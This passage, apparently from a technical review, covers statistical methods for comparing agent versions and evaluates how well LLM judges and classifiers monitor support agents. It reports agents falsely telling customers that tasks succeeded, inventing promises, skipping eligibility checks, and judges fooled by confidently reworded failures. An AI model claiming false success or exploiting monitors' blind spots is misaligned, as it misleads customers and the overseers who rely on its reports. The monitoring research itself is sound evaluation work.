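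To compare two versions, AgentAssay first reduces the fingerprints to a few combined dimensions that hold at least 95% of their variation. It then applies Hotelling's T² test. With n₀ old runs and n₁ new ones, average fingerprints f₀ and f₁, and S for the pooled covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary from run to run and how they vary together, the statistic is

T² = [n₀n₁ / (n₀ + n₁)] · (f₀ − f₁)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f₀ − f₁).

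With a single feature, T² is the square of the t-statistic, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard error of that difference. With several features, multiplying by S⁻¹ gives less weight to differences in features that vary a lot, and avoids counting the same difference twice when two features rise and fall together. A large T² means the averages differ by more than the ordinary variation between runs would explain.

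Bhardwaj's experiments consisted of 7,605 runs by five models in three settings (online shopping, customer support and programming) and cost $227 in total. He compared the methods on four of the models.

| Method | New runs per check | Reported saving | Reported power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, fixed number of runs | 100 | none | 0.00 |
| Pass rate, stopping early | 22 | 78% | 0.00 |
| Fingerprints, stopping early | 20.3 | 80% | 0.86 |
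| Full system, using stored runs | 0 | 100% | 0.94 |

Power normally means the probability that a test detects a real regression. Here every model passed every task, so there was no fall in the pass rate to detect. Bhardwaj says that his figure measures sensitivity to changes in behaviour. But he describes no deliberate change to the agents in this comparison, and experiments with inserted regressions were still in preparation in the March 2026 version of the paper. To a team that cares only about the pass rate, an alarm in 86% of checks on agents that always succeed would be a false-alarm rate of 86%. (The paper also gives the figure as 0.79 in places.)

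The savings also need careful interpretation. Early stopping took exactly 22 runs every time because the agent passed every run. An agent that sometimes failed would need a varying and usually larger number. The 100% saving comes from analysing stored runs, but Bhardwaj points out that a regression test needs new runs of the candidate version because none exist yet. Reusing the old version's runs saves about half the cost. The runs were also short, averaging between 106 and 561 tokens depending on the model, so the results may not apply to agents that work through hundreds of steps.

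### Training a classifier to tell the versions apart

A fingerprint contains only the features its designer chose, whereas a classifier two-sample test trains a classifier to find the differences. The tester labels each output with the version that produced it, trains the classifier on some of the outputs and tests it on the rest. If the versions' outputs don't differ, the classifier can do no better than chance. Suppose the tester holds back 400 tasks, picks the old or the new version's reply to each at random with equal probability, and the classifier identifies the right version for 228 of them, or 57%. The probability of getting at least 228 right by chance is about 0.003, so the two versions' outputs differ.

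The method can use the same word-frequency classifier that a team might train to detect faults, but with each reply labelled by version instead of by whether it contains a fault. The classifier then learns how the new version differs from the old one, whatever the difference is. Both versions' replies to the same task should go in the same set, either training or test. Otherwise the classifier may match a test reply to the training reply on the same subject and give it that reply's label, which is the wrong version.

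*Anosognosia in LLMs* (Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata, 2026) tested whether models can recognise that quantisation has altered them. The researchers had 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of four models answer 3,000 questions. They then passed the answers through the 16-bit model and trained a simple classifier on its internal activations to identify which version had written each answer. The classifier's accuracy stayed just below 40%, where guessing would give 33%. For Gemma 3 27B, it recognised 47.6% of the 4-bit answers but only 29.8% of the 8-bit ones.

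The two versions differed clearly in their internal activations. When the classifier received the activations each version produced while reading a question, it identified the version with nearly 100% accuracy from the first quantised layer through the middle layers, and with more than 80% accuracy in the final third. Quantisation had changed the computation but left few traces in the text.

Izawa and colleagues then trained the 16-bit models directly to recognise the versions from text. After training, accuracy on single answers reached only about 38%. When the models had to pick the answer with a given precision from three answers to the same question, one from each version, accuracy rose from 33% to about 60%. With two answers, it rose from 50% to about 61%. The gain came from the 4-bit answers, which the trained models identified more than 85% of the time when they had other answers for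 comparison. They still confused 8-bit with 16-bit answers.

Comparison probably helps for the same reason pairing helps in McNemar's test. An awkward sentence might come from a difficult question or a damaged model, and another version's answer to the same question helps to tell which. The researchers used ordinary question answering and discarded questions that all three versions answered identically, so recognition would be harder in unfiltered traffic.

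Accuracy just under 40% is of little use for labelling a single answer, but it could be enough to compare versions. In a typical test on 1,000 held-out answers, chance would move the accuracy by only about 1.5 points either way, so a result of 39% would be clear evidence that the versions write differently.

### Changed or worse

T² is the same whichever version counts as the old one, so a rise in average reply length from 100 words to 200 contributes as much as a fall from 200 to 100. The classifier two-sample test is also symmetric, because its accuracy depends only on how separable the two sets of outputs are. Both methods test whether the versions behave identically, so they can detect a difference without showing whether the new version is better, worse or just wordier. For example, a classifier could have identified the later GPT models by the word "goblin" alone, whether or not their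 answers were less accurate.

In the Amazon results, the 8-bit FP8 version of Llama 3.1 8B flipped 2,201 answers, and the version with 8-bit attention and cache flipped 2,283. The first version's flips nearly balanced, with 1,095 for the worse and 1,106 for the better, but the second version's declines outnumbered its improvements by 199. A rule from earlier work, which treats a flip rate of 5% or more as a sign of degradation, would have flagged both versions.

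A version can also get worse while its text barely changes. With 4-bit weights, the same Llama model lost 1.73 points in the Amazon tests, a clearly statistically significant drop. In the anosognosia experiment, which included a 4-bit version of that model, single answers were nearly impossible to recognise. The two studies used different questions, so the comparison is only rough, but a team relying on a text classifier could easily have missed a decline that was obvious when answers were checked for correctness. Rare faults are even harder to detect with a test of average behaviour, since an agent that leaks a password once in 2,000 runs has nearly the same averages as one that never does.

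To show that a version is worse, a test needs a measure on which one direction is clearly better, such as the share of correct refunds. Even then, the result can depend on which measure is used. *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) compared successive versions of ordinary text classifiers, which are much simpler than agents. Retraining raised one classifier's accuracy from 0.46 to 0.73 but made it worse at ignoring extra spaces inserted into the text, which should make no difference. The share of examples on which it behaved as expected with the spaces added fell from 0.69 to 0.45. This share was calculated only on the 7,513 examples that both versions classified correctly without the extra spaces, so the fall wasn't a side effect of the higher accuracy. Whether to release the new version depends on whether its users need the higher accuracy or the ability to ignore stray spaces.

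Tests for change are still useful as an inexpensive first check, particularly when a supplier may have updated a model without notice. A person or a judge can then read the runs that differ most. If the fingerprint shows that the refund agent now makes fewer tool calls, a reviewer still has to find out whether the agent has become more efficient or stopped checking eligibility.

### Checking every day

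The p-values so far assume that the tester looks at the results once, but teams that monitor a deployed agent look repeatedly. If a team runs a test with a 5% false-alarm probability on fresh data every day, and the agent never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. The risk grows more slowly if the team tests all the runs collected so far each day, because successive tests then share data. But a team that continued for long enough would still eventually get a "significant" result from an unchanged agent.

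Sequential tests check the results after each run and stop once the evidence is strong enough. AgentAssay uses the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. It compares two hypotheses about the pass rate, for example that it is 90% or that it has fallen to 80%. After each run, the tester divides the probability of the result under the second hypothesis by its probability under the first, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running total. A pass adds log(0.8/0.9), or −0.118, and a failure adds log(0.2/0.1), or 0.693. If the total reaches log(0.9/0.05) = 2.89, the test ends and reports a regression. If it falls to log(0.1/0.95) = −2.25, the test ends and the new version passes. These limits keep the chance of a false alarm to about 5% and the chance of missing a regression to about 10%. The test can end after five runs if all of them fail, or after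 20 if all of them pass. It needs about 54 runs on average when either hypothesis is exactly right, while a test with a fixed number of runs needs about 100. However, it doesn't use the pairing between versions, because it compares the new version with a fixed standard.

The same idea works for paired comparisons and can be explained as a bet. The team starts with a stake of 1. Whenever a new task flips, they multiply the stake by 1.2 if the result got worse and by 0.8 if it got better. When the versions are equally good, the two outcomes are equally likely and the average multiplier is 1, so the bet has no expected gain. The chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however long the betting goes on and however often the team checks. Statisticians call this stake an e-process, and the bound follows from Ville's inequality.

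Being able to check the result at any time means that the test needs more data to detect a decline. With b = 60 and c = 40, the stake is 1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰, or about 7.5, which is still short of 20, while McNemar's test would report a significant decline from the same data. If the flips continued to split 60 to 40, the stake would pass 20 after about 150 flips in total, which means 1,500 tasks at a 10% flip rate. The tasks must also be new. Running the same suite every night doesn't add independent tasks, and multiplying the stake again for the same flips would break the guarantee.

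*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster et al., 2026) uses an e-process for a different purpose, to stop a single run that is likely to fail. A judge or a similar model scores the run after every step. E-valuator uses past runs to estimate how many times more likely the scores so far would be in an unsuccessful run than in a successful one, and raises an alarm when this ratio crosses a threshold.

Ville's inequality would supply the threshold if the ratio were exact. Because E-valuator has to estimate the ratio, it calibrates the threshold on a separate set of successful runs. It records the highest ratio reached at any step in each run, then chooses a threshold that few of these maxima exceed, with a margin for the limited size of the set. With a chosen probability, such as 95%, the calibration runs will yield a threshold that raises an alarm, at any step, in no more than a chosen share of successful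 runs. To limit false alarms to 5% of successful runs with 95% confidence, the method needs at least 59 labelled successful runs, and with fewer it never raises an alarm.

In experiments with three agents and six sets of questions, E-valuator's false-alarm rates stayed below the chosen limits, while those from the judge's raw scores often exceeded them. With a 40% limit on the question-answering benchmark HotpotQA, E-valuator stopped 78% of unsuccessful runs and 31% of successful ones, compared with 84% and 60% using the raw scores. A 40% limit is too lax for many uses because it can stop nearly a third of successful runs. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, early stopping cut token use by 16% but lowered overall accuracy from 57% to 49%.

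The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures, though Sadhuka and colleagues note that a user can swap the two and limit misses instead. It also depends on the definition of success, which in their work is a correct final output. If a refund agent skips the eligibility check but pays the right amount, the run counts as a success, so an alarm about the missing check would be a false alarm. The limit applies to each run separately, so at 5% a team should expect up to 50 false alarms in 1,000 successful runs even if the agent never changes.

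The main restriction on comparing versions is that new runs must resemble the calibration runs. If an update lowers the judge's scores for good runs, as the curter style did, the false-alarm rate can exceed the limit. To restore the guarantee, the team has to collect and label successful runs from the new version. Until then, it can't use the number of alarms to decide whether that version is worse.

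## A support-desk experiment with inserted faults

Estimating a judge's error rates requires labelled runs, but human labels are slow to collect and sometimes wrong. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi avoided both problems by inserting faults into correct runs. He could then compare a judge's verdicts on the same run with and without the fault.

### The desk, the script and the faults

The agent at the simulated desk has one tool for each step of the refund procedure and another for escalating a case. It receives six kinds of request in nearly equal numbers. In two kinds, the customer is due a refund, in full for one and minus a restocking fee for the other. In the other four, the agent should escalate because the refund window has expired, the item is non-refundable, the order belongs to someone else, or the shop has already refunded it.

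In the correct runs, the agent is a fixed script, not a language model. It follows the written procedure in six steps, and an automatic test confirms that it breaks no rule and reaches the right outcome on every request.

Mohammadi then copied these runs and made one edit to each copy to insert a fault. After each edit he replayed the tool calls in a fresh instance of the desk, so the faulty runs contain tool results the desk actually returned. For example, if the edit invents a product code, the policy lookup fails. A faulty copy's clean parent is the correct run it was copied from. He made 50 faulty copies for each of six fault types, which together with 100 clean runs gives 400 labelled runs.

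| Fault | The edit | Wrong refund or missing escalation? | Reply changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | No | No |
| Invented argument | Requests the policy for a product code that doesn't exist | No | No |
| Skipped check | Refunds the full price without checking eligibility | Only if a restocking fee applies | No |
| Wrong amount | Checks eligibility but ignores the restocking fee | Yes | No |
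| Early stop | Sends a holding message and neither refunds nor escalates | Yes | Yes |
| Invented promise | Adds an unsupported statement to the reply | No | Yes |

Two of the judges use the same open model, Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 14 billion parameters. The reply-only judge receives the request and the final reply, with an instruction to report a fault only if the reply gives a reason to. The step-checking judge receives every thought, tool call and tool result, with an instruction to check each step against the procedure. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, also worked as a step-checking judge with the same prompt. (A majority vote over three verdicts from the 14B step-checking judge brought no measurable gain.)

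For comparison, Mohammadi wrote a rule checker with eight rules, one of which requires a passed eligibility check before a refund. It flags every fault of four types and no clean runs. It misses every wrong-tool fault and every invented promise, because no rule requires the policy lookup or checks the reply's text.

### Why a hidden fault gives zero discrimination

Suppose a judge grades n faulty copies and their clean parents. Let b be the number of pairs in which it flags only the faulty copy, and c the number in which it flags only the parent. Its paired discrimination is

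Δ = (b − c)/n,

which equals its flag rate on the faulty copies minus its flag rate on their parents. As in McNemar's test, pairs with the same verdict on both sides cancel out. A judge that flags every faulty copy and no parent has a Δ of 1, and a judge that flags everything has a Δ of 0.

Now take a fault that leaves the judge's view unchanged. Write V(x) for the view of a run x, and g(v) for the probability that the judge flags a run when its view is v. This probability can depend only on v, because the judge receives nothing else. For a faulty copy x with clean parent x₀, the expected difference between the two verdicts is

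g(V(x)) − g(V(x₀)).

If the fault doesn't change the view, V(x) = V(x₀) and the difference is zero. This holds for every such pair, so the expected Δ is also zero. The judge's recall is the average of g(V(x)) over the faulty copies, and it could still be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

The proof applies to classifiers and to judges of any capability, but not to a judge that can query the order database, because that judge's verdict would depend on more than the text it receives. When Mohammadi ran the reply-only judge with random sampling turned off, it returned the same verdict, confidence and reasoning for both runs in all 151 pairs with identical replies.

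In a version comparison, Δ replaces r − f, the gap between recall and false-alarm rate. If an update inserts a fault into runs that would otherwise have been correct, a 10-point rise in the fault rate changes the flag rate by 10 × Δ points on average. For a hidden fault, the average change is zero.

### What the judges caught

The paired figures below cover the 251 faults whose clean parents were among the 100 clean runs.

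| Detector | Recall, all faults | False-alarm rate | Δ, all faults | Δ, reply unchanged | Δ, reply changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checker | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Reply-only judge, 14B | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| Step-checking judge, 14B | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Step-checking judge, 8B | 0.99 | 1.00 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.00 |

Four fault types were not visible in the replies, and the reply-only judge's recall on them was 34% for wrong tools, 34% for invented arguments, 74% for skipped checks and 76% for wrong amounts. The last two figures are high because the judge tended to flag any reply that announced a refund, and skipped checks and wrong amounts occur only in the test set's refund cases. Among correct runs, it flagged 23 of the 34 that ended in a refund, but only 10 of the 66 that ended in an escalation. The high recall is therefore not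 evidence that the judge can usually infer an earlier fault from a reply. The other two fault types occur across all six kinds of request, and recall on them was close to the overall false-alarm rate of 33%.

Subtracting that overall rate from the recall would not have fixed the problem, because wrong amounts would still get 76 − 33 = 43 points, which looks like real detection. The recall has to be compared with the flag rate on the same requests, which the clean parents provide. The judge's tendency to flag refunds could also distort a comparison of two versions on live traffic. If the share of requests from customers due a refund rose from a third to half, the judge's flag rate on correct runs would rise from 33% to about 41%, even with no change in the agent.

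Grouping the faults by seriousness is also misleading, because it makes the reply-only judge appear to catch most of the serious ones. The judge flagged 84% of faults that led to a wrong refund or a missing escalation and 45% of the rest, but paired discrimination was only 0.39 for the serious faults and 0.05 for the others. Of the judge's 105 flags on serious faults, 55 were on replies identical to those of correct runs.

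Three-quarters of the runs in the test set are faulty. If only 5% of 1,000 runs were faulty, the reply-only judge would flag about 31 of the 50 faulty runs, given its recall of 0.613, and about 314 of the 950 correct ones, given its false-alarm rate of 0.33. Its precision would be 31/345, or about 0.09, so a reviewer would read about ten false alarms for every real fault. Picking runs at random would give a precision of 0.05, and the judge would do no better than that on hidden faults spread evenly over all requests.

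The 14B step-checking judge flagged every fault of the four types that leave the reply unchanged, and none of the 100 clean runs. Excluding early stops, where the fault is an action that never happened, it also named the exact step for all 209 faults it detected. It was less reliable at naming the fault type, which it got wrong in 74 of its 257 detections. For example, it classed 35 of the 50 invented arguments as wrong tools. A team could therefore trust its total number of flags more than its counts for each type.

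However, the judge flagged only 9 of 50 invented promises, although it had the evidence it needed to catch them. Mohammadi used only four invented sentences across these runs. The judge flagged the one about a voucher all eight times it appeared, and the other three only once in 42 runs. In one missed case, the reply ends "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although no tool result mentions a subscription. The judge went through all six steps, concluded that the agent had followed the procedure correctly, and gave its verdict a confidence of 0.92. A keyword search found that 39 of the judge's 41 written explanations for the missed faults discussed the reply, and 11 mentioned the invented content and accepted it. If an update made an agent promise couriers or replacements that didn't exist, this judge's flag rate would hardly rise.

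The 8B judge flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one. Its F1 score, a common average of precision and recall, was 0.85, well above the reply-only judge's 0.71. But a detector that flagged all 400 runs would score 0.86, because so much of the set is faulty. The 8B judge's flags alone would not help a team tell faulty runs from clean ones, though it also named the step with the inserted fault in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged. Because the judge was tested with only one prompt, it is unclear whether the model or the prompt caused the excess flags.

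*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) used matched controls to expose the same kind of failure. Judges had to flag answers that cited a technical standard after a newer one had replaced it. The controls set the same question before the replacement, when the citation was correct. In the pilot, a 32B open model flagged almost every old citation regardless of the date, so it would have had a high catch rate without checking anything. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 passed nearly all the controls. Stronger judges may therefore be less prone to flagging everything, but even they can't detect a fault that doesn't appear in what they are shown.

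### What the judge sees and what it has to do

The reply-only and step-checking judges differ in both view and instruction, so the first experiment can't show which difference mattered. In October 2026, after publishing his predictions, Mohammadi ran the 14B model with all four combinations of view and instruction. He also graded the 41 clean parents that the first experiment had left out, so that every fault could be compared with its clean parent.

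| View | Instruction | False alarms, 141 clean runs | Δ, reply unchanged | Δ, reply changed | Δ, invented promises only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | Judge the reply | 23% | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Reply only | Check each step | 16% | −0.01 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| All steps | Judge the reply | 0% | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| All steps | Check each step | 0% | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.18 |

Without the steps, the judge couldn't detect a fault that left the reply unchanged, whichever instruction it was given. The −0.01 comes from one pair of identical prompts that received different verdicts, because the software wasn't perfectly repeatable even with random sampling turned off.

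Even with all the steps in the prompt, the judge's instruction clearly affected which faults it flagged. When Mohammadi asked the judge only about the reply, it still flagged all 100 refunds that skipped the check or paid the wrong amount, but only 32 of the 50 invented arguments and 6 of the 50 wrong tools. Those last two types of fault don't affect the refund or the escalation, which may be why the judge missed them when asked only about the reply. A team that adds the steps to a judge's prompt should therefore also change the judge's instruction.

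None of the combinations detected invented promises well. The highest figure, 0.26, came from the judge that was given all the steps but asked to assess only the reply. Its lead over the step-checking judge was small enough to be due to chance.

### The same prompt on different software

The follow-up also showed by accident how unstable a judge can be. The October runs repeated the reply-only prompt from August with the same model weights and settings. The only change Mohammadi reports in how he ran the model is an upgrade of Ollama, the program that serves it, from version 0.30.11 to 0.33.3.

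The reply-only judge changed its verdict on 111 of the 400 runs. Its recall on the four hidden fault types fell from 34–76% to 20–26%, with the largest drop being 54 points. It flagged 23 of the same 100 clean runs, down from 33. Its paired discrimination on the hidden faults was zero both times, because whenever its verdict on a faulty copy changed, its verdict on the parent changed in the same way.

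Mohammadi attributes the shift to the new software. The output format had also changed, but this did not cause the shift, since rerunning the August format in October gave the same decisions as the new format. He doesn't report rerunning the old software in October, so another change to the machine could have contributed.

Other studies make the software explanation plausible. In *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference*, Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) ran three small models on five serving programs with random sampling turned off. Moving a 1.5B version of Qwen 2.5 from one program to another, vLLM, changed its benchmark scores by 2.5 points on average. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) summarises a larger comparison by Pape and colleagues, in which one model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics varied by 16.6 points across five programs. Both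 studies graded models' answers across different programs, whereas Mohammadi's judge moved between two versions of one program.

The shift was much larger than ordinary variation between repeated verdicts. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times as a judge on identical inputs and found that about 5% of its verdicts flipped. Those flips mostly averaged out, and none of the ten models being compared switched between beating and losing to the reference model. In the support-desk experiment, 28% of verdicts changed, and so did the overall flag rate on correct runs.

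Suppose a team uses this judge to compare two versions of the refund agent, both of which are faultless and write the same replies. The team grades the old version in August and stores the results, then updates Ollama and grades the new version in October. The flag rate falls from 33% to 23%. With 1,000 runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is about 2 points, so the team would be confident that the agent had improved. If the Ollama versions had come in the opposite order, the agent would have appeared to get 10 points worse. As with the curter style, giving both versions of the agent the same tasks would not prevent this error.

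If the new version also skipped the eligibility check before every refund, but its replies stayed the same, the flag rate would still fall to 23% and the team would report an improvement. Faults that do change the reply could also go unnoticed. Across all six fault types, the reply-only judge's paired discrimination in October was 0.15, so an update would have to introduce this mix of faults into about two-thirds of the correct runs to push the flag rate back up by 10 points.

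The step-checking judge was far more stable. It kept its verdict on 392 of the 400 runs, and the eight changes were all on early stops and invented promises. Although the new software changed the wording of every explanation, the judge still flagged all the faults that left the reply unchanged. A judge that receives only the reply has no evidence about the hidden steps, so small numerical differences can probably change its verdict more easily. A team can avoid the problem by keeping the old version's runs and regrading them with the new version's on the same software. Mohammadi took the same precaution by comparing the four October combinations only with each other.

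### From inserted faults to a real agent

The zero for hidden faults follows from the proof, but the other figures come from one simulated desk and two models that are small by 2026 standards. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) also found that six open models given only the final answer could not distinguish runs with hidden faults from correct runs in medical-record tasks, and that they flagged 56% of the correct runs.

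The clean runs were probably easier to grade than real ones. They all follow the same script, which branches only between refund and escalation, so they resemble each other far more than 100 runs by a language model would. The upper limit of 3.6% on the step-checking judge's false-alarm rate accounts for the small sample but not for this similarity. The faults are also artificial, because each copy has a single edit, while a real agent's first mistake often leads to others. Where the edit changed the amount refunded, the reply still gave the original amount, which gave any judge that could see the steps an extra clue.

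Mohammadi therefore also had Qwen 2.5 14B handle 60 requests as the agent. The rule checker and a check of the final outcome labeled 13 of the runs as faulty. In all 13, the agent stopped early, and 10 of them involved orders that the shop had already refunded. The same model then graded the runs with two of the October prompts.

| Judge | Flagged, of 13 faulty runs | Flagged, of 47 other runs |
|---|---|---|
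| Reply only, judge the reply | 11 | 18 |
| All steps, check each step | 6 | 4 |

The step-checking judge caught 44 of the 50 inserted early stops but only 6 of these 13. With so few faulty runs, its true recall could be anywhere from about 19% to 75%. In all seven misses, the agent looked up the order, stopped, and wrote a reply that sounded as if the problem had been solved. The inserted early stops were much easier to recognise because they always ended with the same message, that the agent was looking into the matter and would get back to the customer.

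The step-checking judge also flagged 4 of the 47 other runs, compared with none of the scripted ones. The agent had repeated a tool call in all four. Since the rule checker can't detect a wrong-tool fault, some of these flags may be correct. The reply-only judge caught more of the faulty runs but also flagged 38% of the others. These runs have no clean parents, so part of its apparent success could again come from the kinds of request in which the faults occurred. The agent and the judges were the same model, which might make a judge more likely to accept the agent's mistakes.

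The reply differed from the script's in all 60 runs, including those where the agent did everything right. When a real agent skips a check, its wording may also change, and a detector could rely on that wording without any evidence of the missing step, as the classifier that learned the phrase "all set" did.

The experiment measures which faults a judge can catch, but not how common each fault is. The rule checker found no skipped checks or wrong amounts among the 60 runs, so hidden faults could be rare for this agent, though they may be more common elsewhere. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) studied GPT-5, Kimi K2 Thinking and Mistral Large 3 on airline and retail support tasks. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes violated procedure or failed to serve the customer properly. A GPT-5 judge labelled these runs, and its false alarms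 could inflate the figures. Many of the violations were false statements in the agent's messages to the customer, so a reply-only judge might catch some of them.

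## False success: judges against word-frequency classifiers

Advani studied false success, in which an agent tells the customer that a task is complete when the environment shows that it isn't. Unlike Mohammadi's script, agents commit this fault on their own. Simple classifiers detected it much better than judges did, but Advani did not test the two on equal terms, and some of the gap may come from how he chose and labelled the runs.

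### Labelling the runs

The larger set contains 9,876 runs by eight models on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The benchmark compares the database at the end of each run with the correct result. By that test, 8,146 runs succeeded and 1,730 failed.

In many failed runs, the agent admits that it could not do what the customer asked. To separate these from false successes, Advani applied two text search patterns (regular expressions) to the agent's last message. One matches wording that claims success, such as "successfully" or "has been", and the other matches admissions of failure, such as "I cannot" or a transfer to a human. A failed run counts as a false success if only the first pattern matches, and as an honest failure if only the second does. Advani found 616 false successes and 753 honest failures, and set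 aside the other 361 failed runs, where both patterns matched or neither did. A person who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them.

The smaller set comes from AppWorld, where coding agents operate simulated apps for email, payments and shopping. These agents record "success" or "fail" in a database field when they finish, so the labels don't depend on wording. A false success is a run that the agent recorded as a success but that failed the benchmark's tests. Advani excluded two agent designs that never record failure and runs with no recorded status. That left 1,425 false successes and 454 honest failures, with no successful runs for comparison.

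### From word counts to a score

On tau2-bench, the classifiers learned to separate false successes from successful runs. The linear classifier is the TF-IDF and logistic regression model described earlier, with up to 30,000 words and two-word phrases as its terms.

The other simple classifier, XGBoost, uses the same term weights but replaces the single list of coefficients with 300 small decision trees. Each tree applies up to six yes-or-no tests to the run, such as whether the weight of "refund of" exceeds some value, and outputs a number. The sum of the 300 numbers goes through the same logistic function. Training adds the trees one at a time, and each new tree reduces the error left by those before it. Unlike the linear model, the trees can treat "successfully" differently depending on which other terms the run contains.

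For AppWorld, the terms are the agent's calls to the apps, such as GET_amazon_cart, which reads a shopping cart. Advani also trained DeBERTa, a neural network with 184 million parameters, but it did no better than the simple models on unseen tasks.

| Test runs | Linear | Trees | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench, chosen at random | 0.913 | 0.940 | 0.933 |
| tau2-bench, unseen model | 0.904 | 0.913 | 0.895 |
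| tau2-bench, unseen tasks | 0.849 | 0.825 | 0.827 |
| tau2-bench, unseen domain (airline or shop) | 0.696 | 0.665 | 0.660 |
| AppWorld, chosen at random | 0.879 | 0.972 | not reported |
| AppWorld, unseen model | not reported | 0.856 | not reported |
| AppWorld, unseen tasks | 0.915 | 0.953 | 0.923 |

All the figures are AUROCs. The random split is the easiest test because runs of the same task can appear in both the training and the test data. If most agents fail a certain customer's request, a classifier can learn to associate the customer's name with failure. Testing on unseen tasks prevents this and lowers the AUROC on tau2-bench to between 0.83 and 0.85.

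The classifier must be doing more than recognising which model wrote the text. False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures but 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's, so anything typical of Qwen's style would be a useful clue. In the unseen-model test, however, all the test runs come from one model that was absent from training, so recognising it can't help to rank the runs against each other. The average AUROC on tau2-bench is still about 0.91, though the classifier had seen the same tasks in training. None of these splits withholds both the task and the model, as happens when a team's new model handles new requests. The nearest test used 2024 runs on tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, for training and runs on tau2-bench for testing, and the AUROC was about 0.7.

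The low figures for an unseen domain have two possible causes. Advani blames vocabulary, since an airline and a shop use different words and tools. The pooled tests may also be too easy. Telecoms runs make up 44% of the successes but only 15 of the 616 false successes, so a classifier could reach an AUROC of 0.71 just by scoring telecoms runs lower than the rest. That doesn't help when all the test runs come from one domain. With 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain, the linear classifier recovered to 0.83, so it can probably find a real signal within a domain, although some of those examples may share tasks with the test runs. The tree model got worse with the same examples.

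Every run in the AppWorld set failed, and the label is what the agent wrote in its status field, so a monitor could separate the two groups perfectly by reading that field. The test doesn't measure the hard part of monitoring a deployed agent, which is distinguishing a false success from a real one when the agent has recorded "success" in both.

### Did the classifier copy the labelling rule?

Every false success on tau2-bench contains a phrase from the first search pattern, because that is how it got its label. Successful runs have no such requirement. Suppose a share m of them would also match the first pattern and not the second. A detector that applied the labelling rule and nothing more would give all the false successes and a share m of the successful runs the same high score. With ties counting half, its AUROC would be

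(1 − m) + m/2 = 1 − m/2.

If m were 30%, the rule alone would score 0.85, as much as the linear classifier did on unseen tasks. Advani doesn't report m. Many of the classifier's most important terms, including "has been", "successfully" and "all set", also appear in the search pattern.

He did run two controls on the tau2-bench text. Removing the 30 most important terms lowered the AUROC only from 0.940 to 0.939. This is weak evidence, because those terms carried just 22% of the total importance and related phrases can take their place. Hiding the last message was a more convincing control. The AUROC was still 0.924, so the classifier can work without the text that determined the labels. But earlier messages can contain similar claims, and with a random split the classifier could still have used cues to the task or domain. A stricter control would compare false successes only with successful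 runs whose last message matches the same pattern.

### The judges' results

Advani tested five judges on about 200 tau2-bench runs, nearly half of them false successes. Each judge assessed the runs in five setups: the whole run, the run without its last message, the run without any of the agent's prose, the whole run with a checklist, and the whole run with an instruction to go through it turn by turn. Three judges also received the benchmark's task specification, including the list of expected actions.

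| Input | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run | 0.576 | 0.573 | 0.478 | 0.488 | 0.530 |
| No last message | 0.640 | 0.551 | 0.554 | 0.521 | 0.534 |
| Checklist | 0.576 | 0.517 | 0.522 | 0.494 | 0.538 |
| No agent prose | 0.605 | 0.545 | 0.550 | 0.545 | 0.479 |
| Turn by turn | 0.590 | 0.535 | 0.513 | 0.458 | 0.500 |
| Task specification | 0.632 | not run | not run | 0.529 | 0.528 |

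No combination exceeds 0.65. With so few runs, each figure has a standard error of about 0.04, so most are indistinguishable from chance.

On AppWorld the best judge scored only 0.54, but this low score doesn't show that the judge was wrong. The judges assessed whether the agent had completed the task, and the correct answer was "no" for every run. A perfect judge would therefore have given every run the same rating and scored 0.5.

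### Confident wording as a misleading cue

Advani hypothesizes that judges treat a confident closing message as evidence of completion. GPT-4o, Sonnet 4.5 and Llama gave confidently worded runs suspicion scores that were, on average, 0.27 to 0.36 lower than those for runs in which the agent admitted failure. An agent's admission of failure is good evidence that it failed, so this difference alone is not a mistake.

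His rewriting test is better evidence because it changed only the wording. GPT-4o rewrote the last message of 50 honest failures to claim success, leaving the tool calls unchanged. As judges, GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict on 11 of 45 runs (24%). The new wording misled them, since the tasks had still failed. The tree classifier changed its verdict on 10 of 50 runs (20%), but it was right to do so because it detects false success, and a failed run that claims completion is a false success by definition. It missed the other 40, possibly because it had learned the agents' usual phrases too closely to recognise GPT-4o's.

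Other experiments found similar effects outside agent monitoring. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), rewriting research papers in more confident language, with the same scientific content, raised the scores that language models gave as reviewers, often by enough to turn a rejection into an acceptance. The size of the effect can also depend on the prompt. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), more assertive phrasing shifted the probability of a judge's verdict by at most 0.02 under one prompting procedure and by 0.08 to 0.14 under another.

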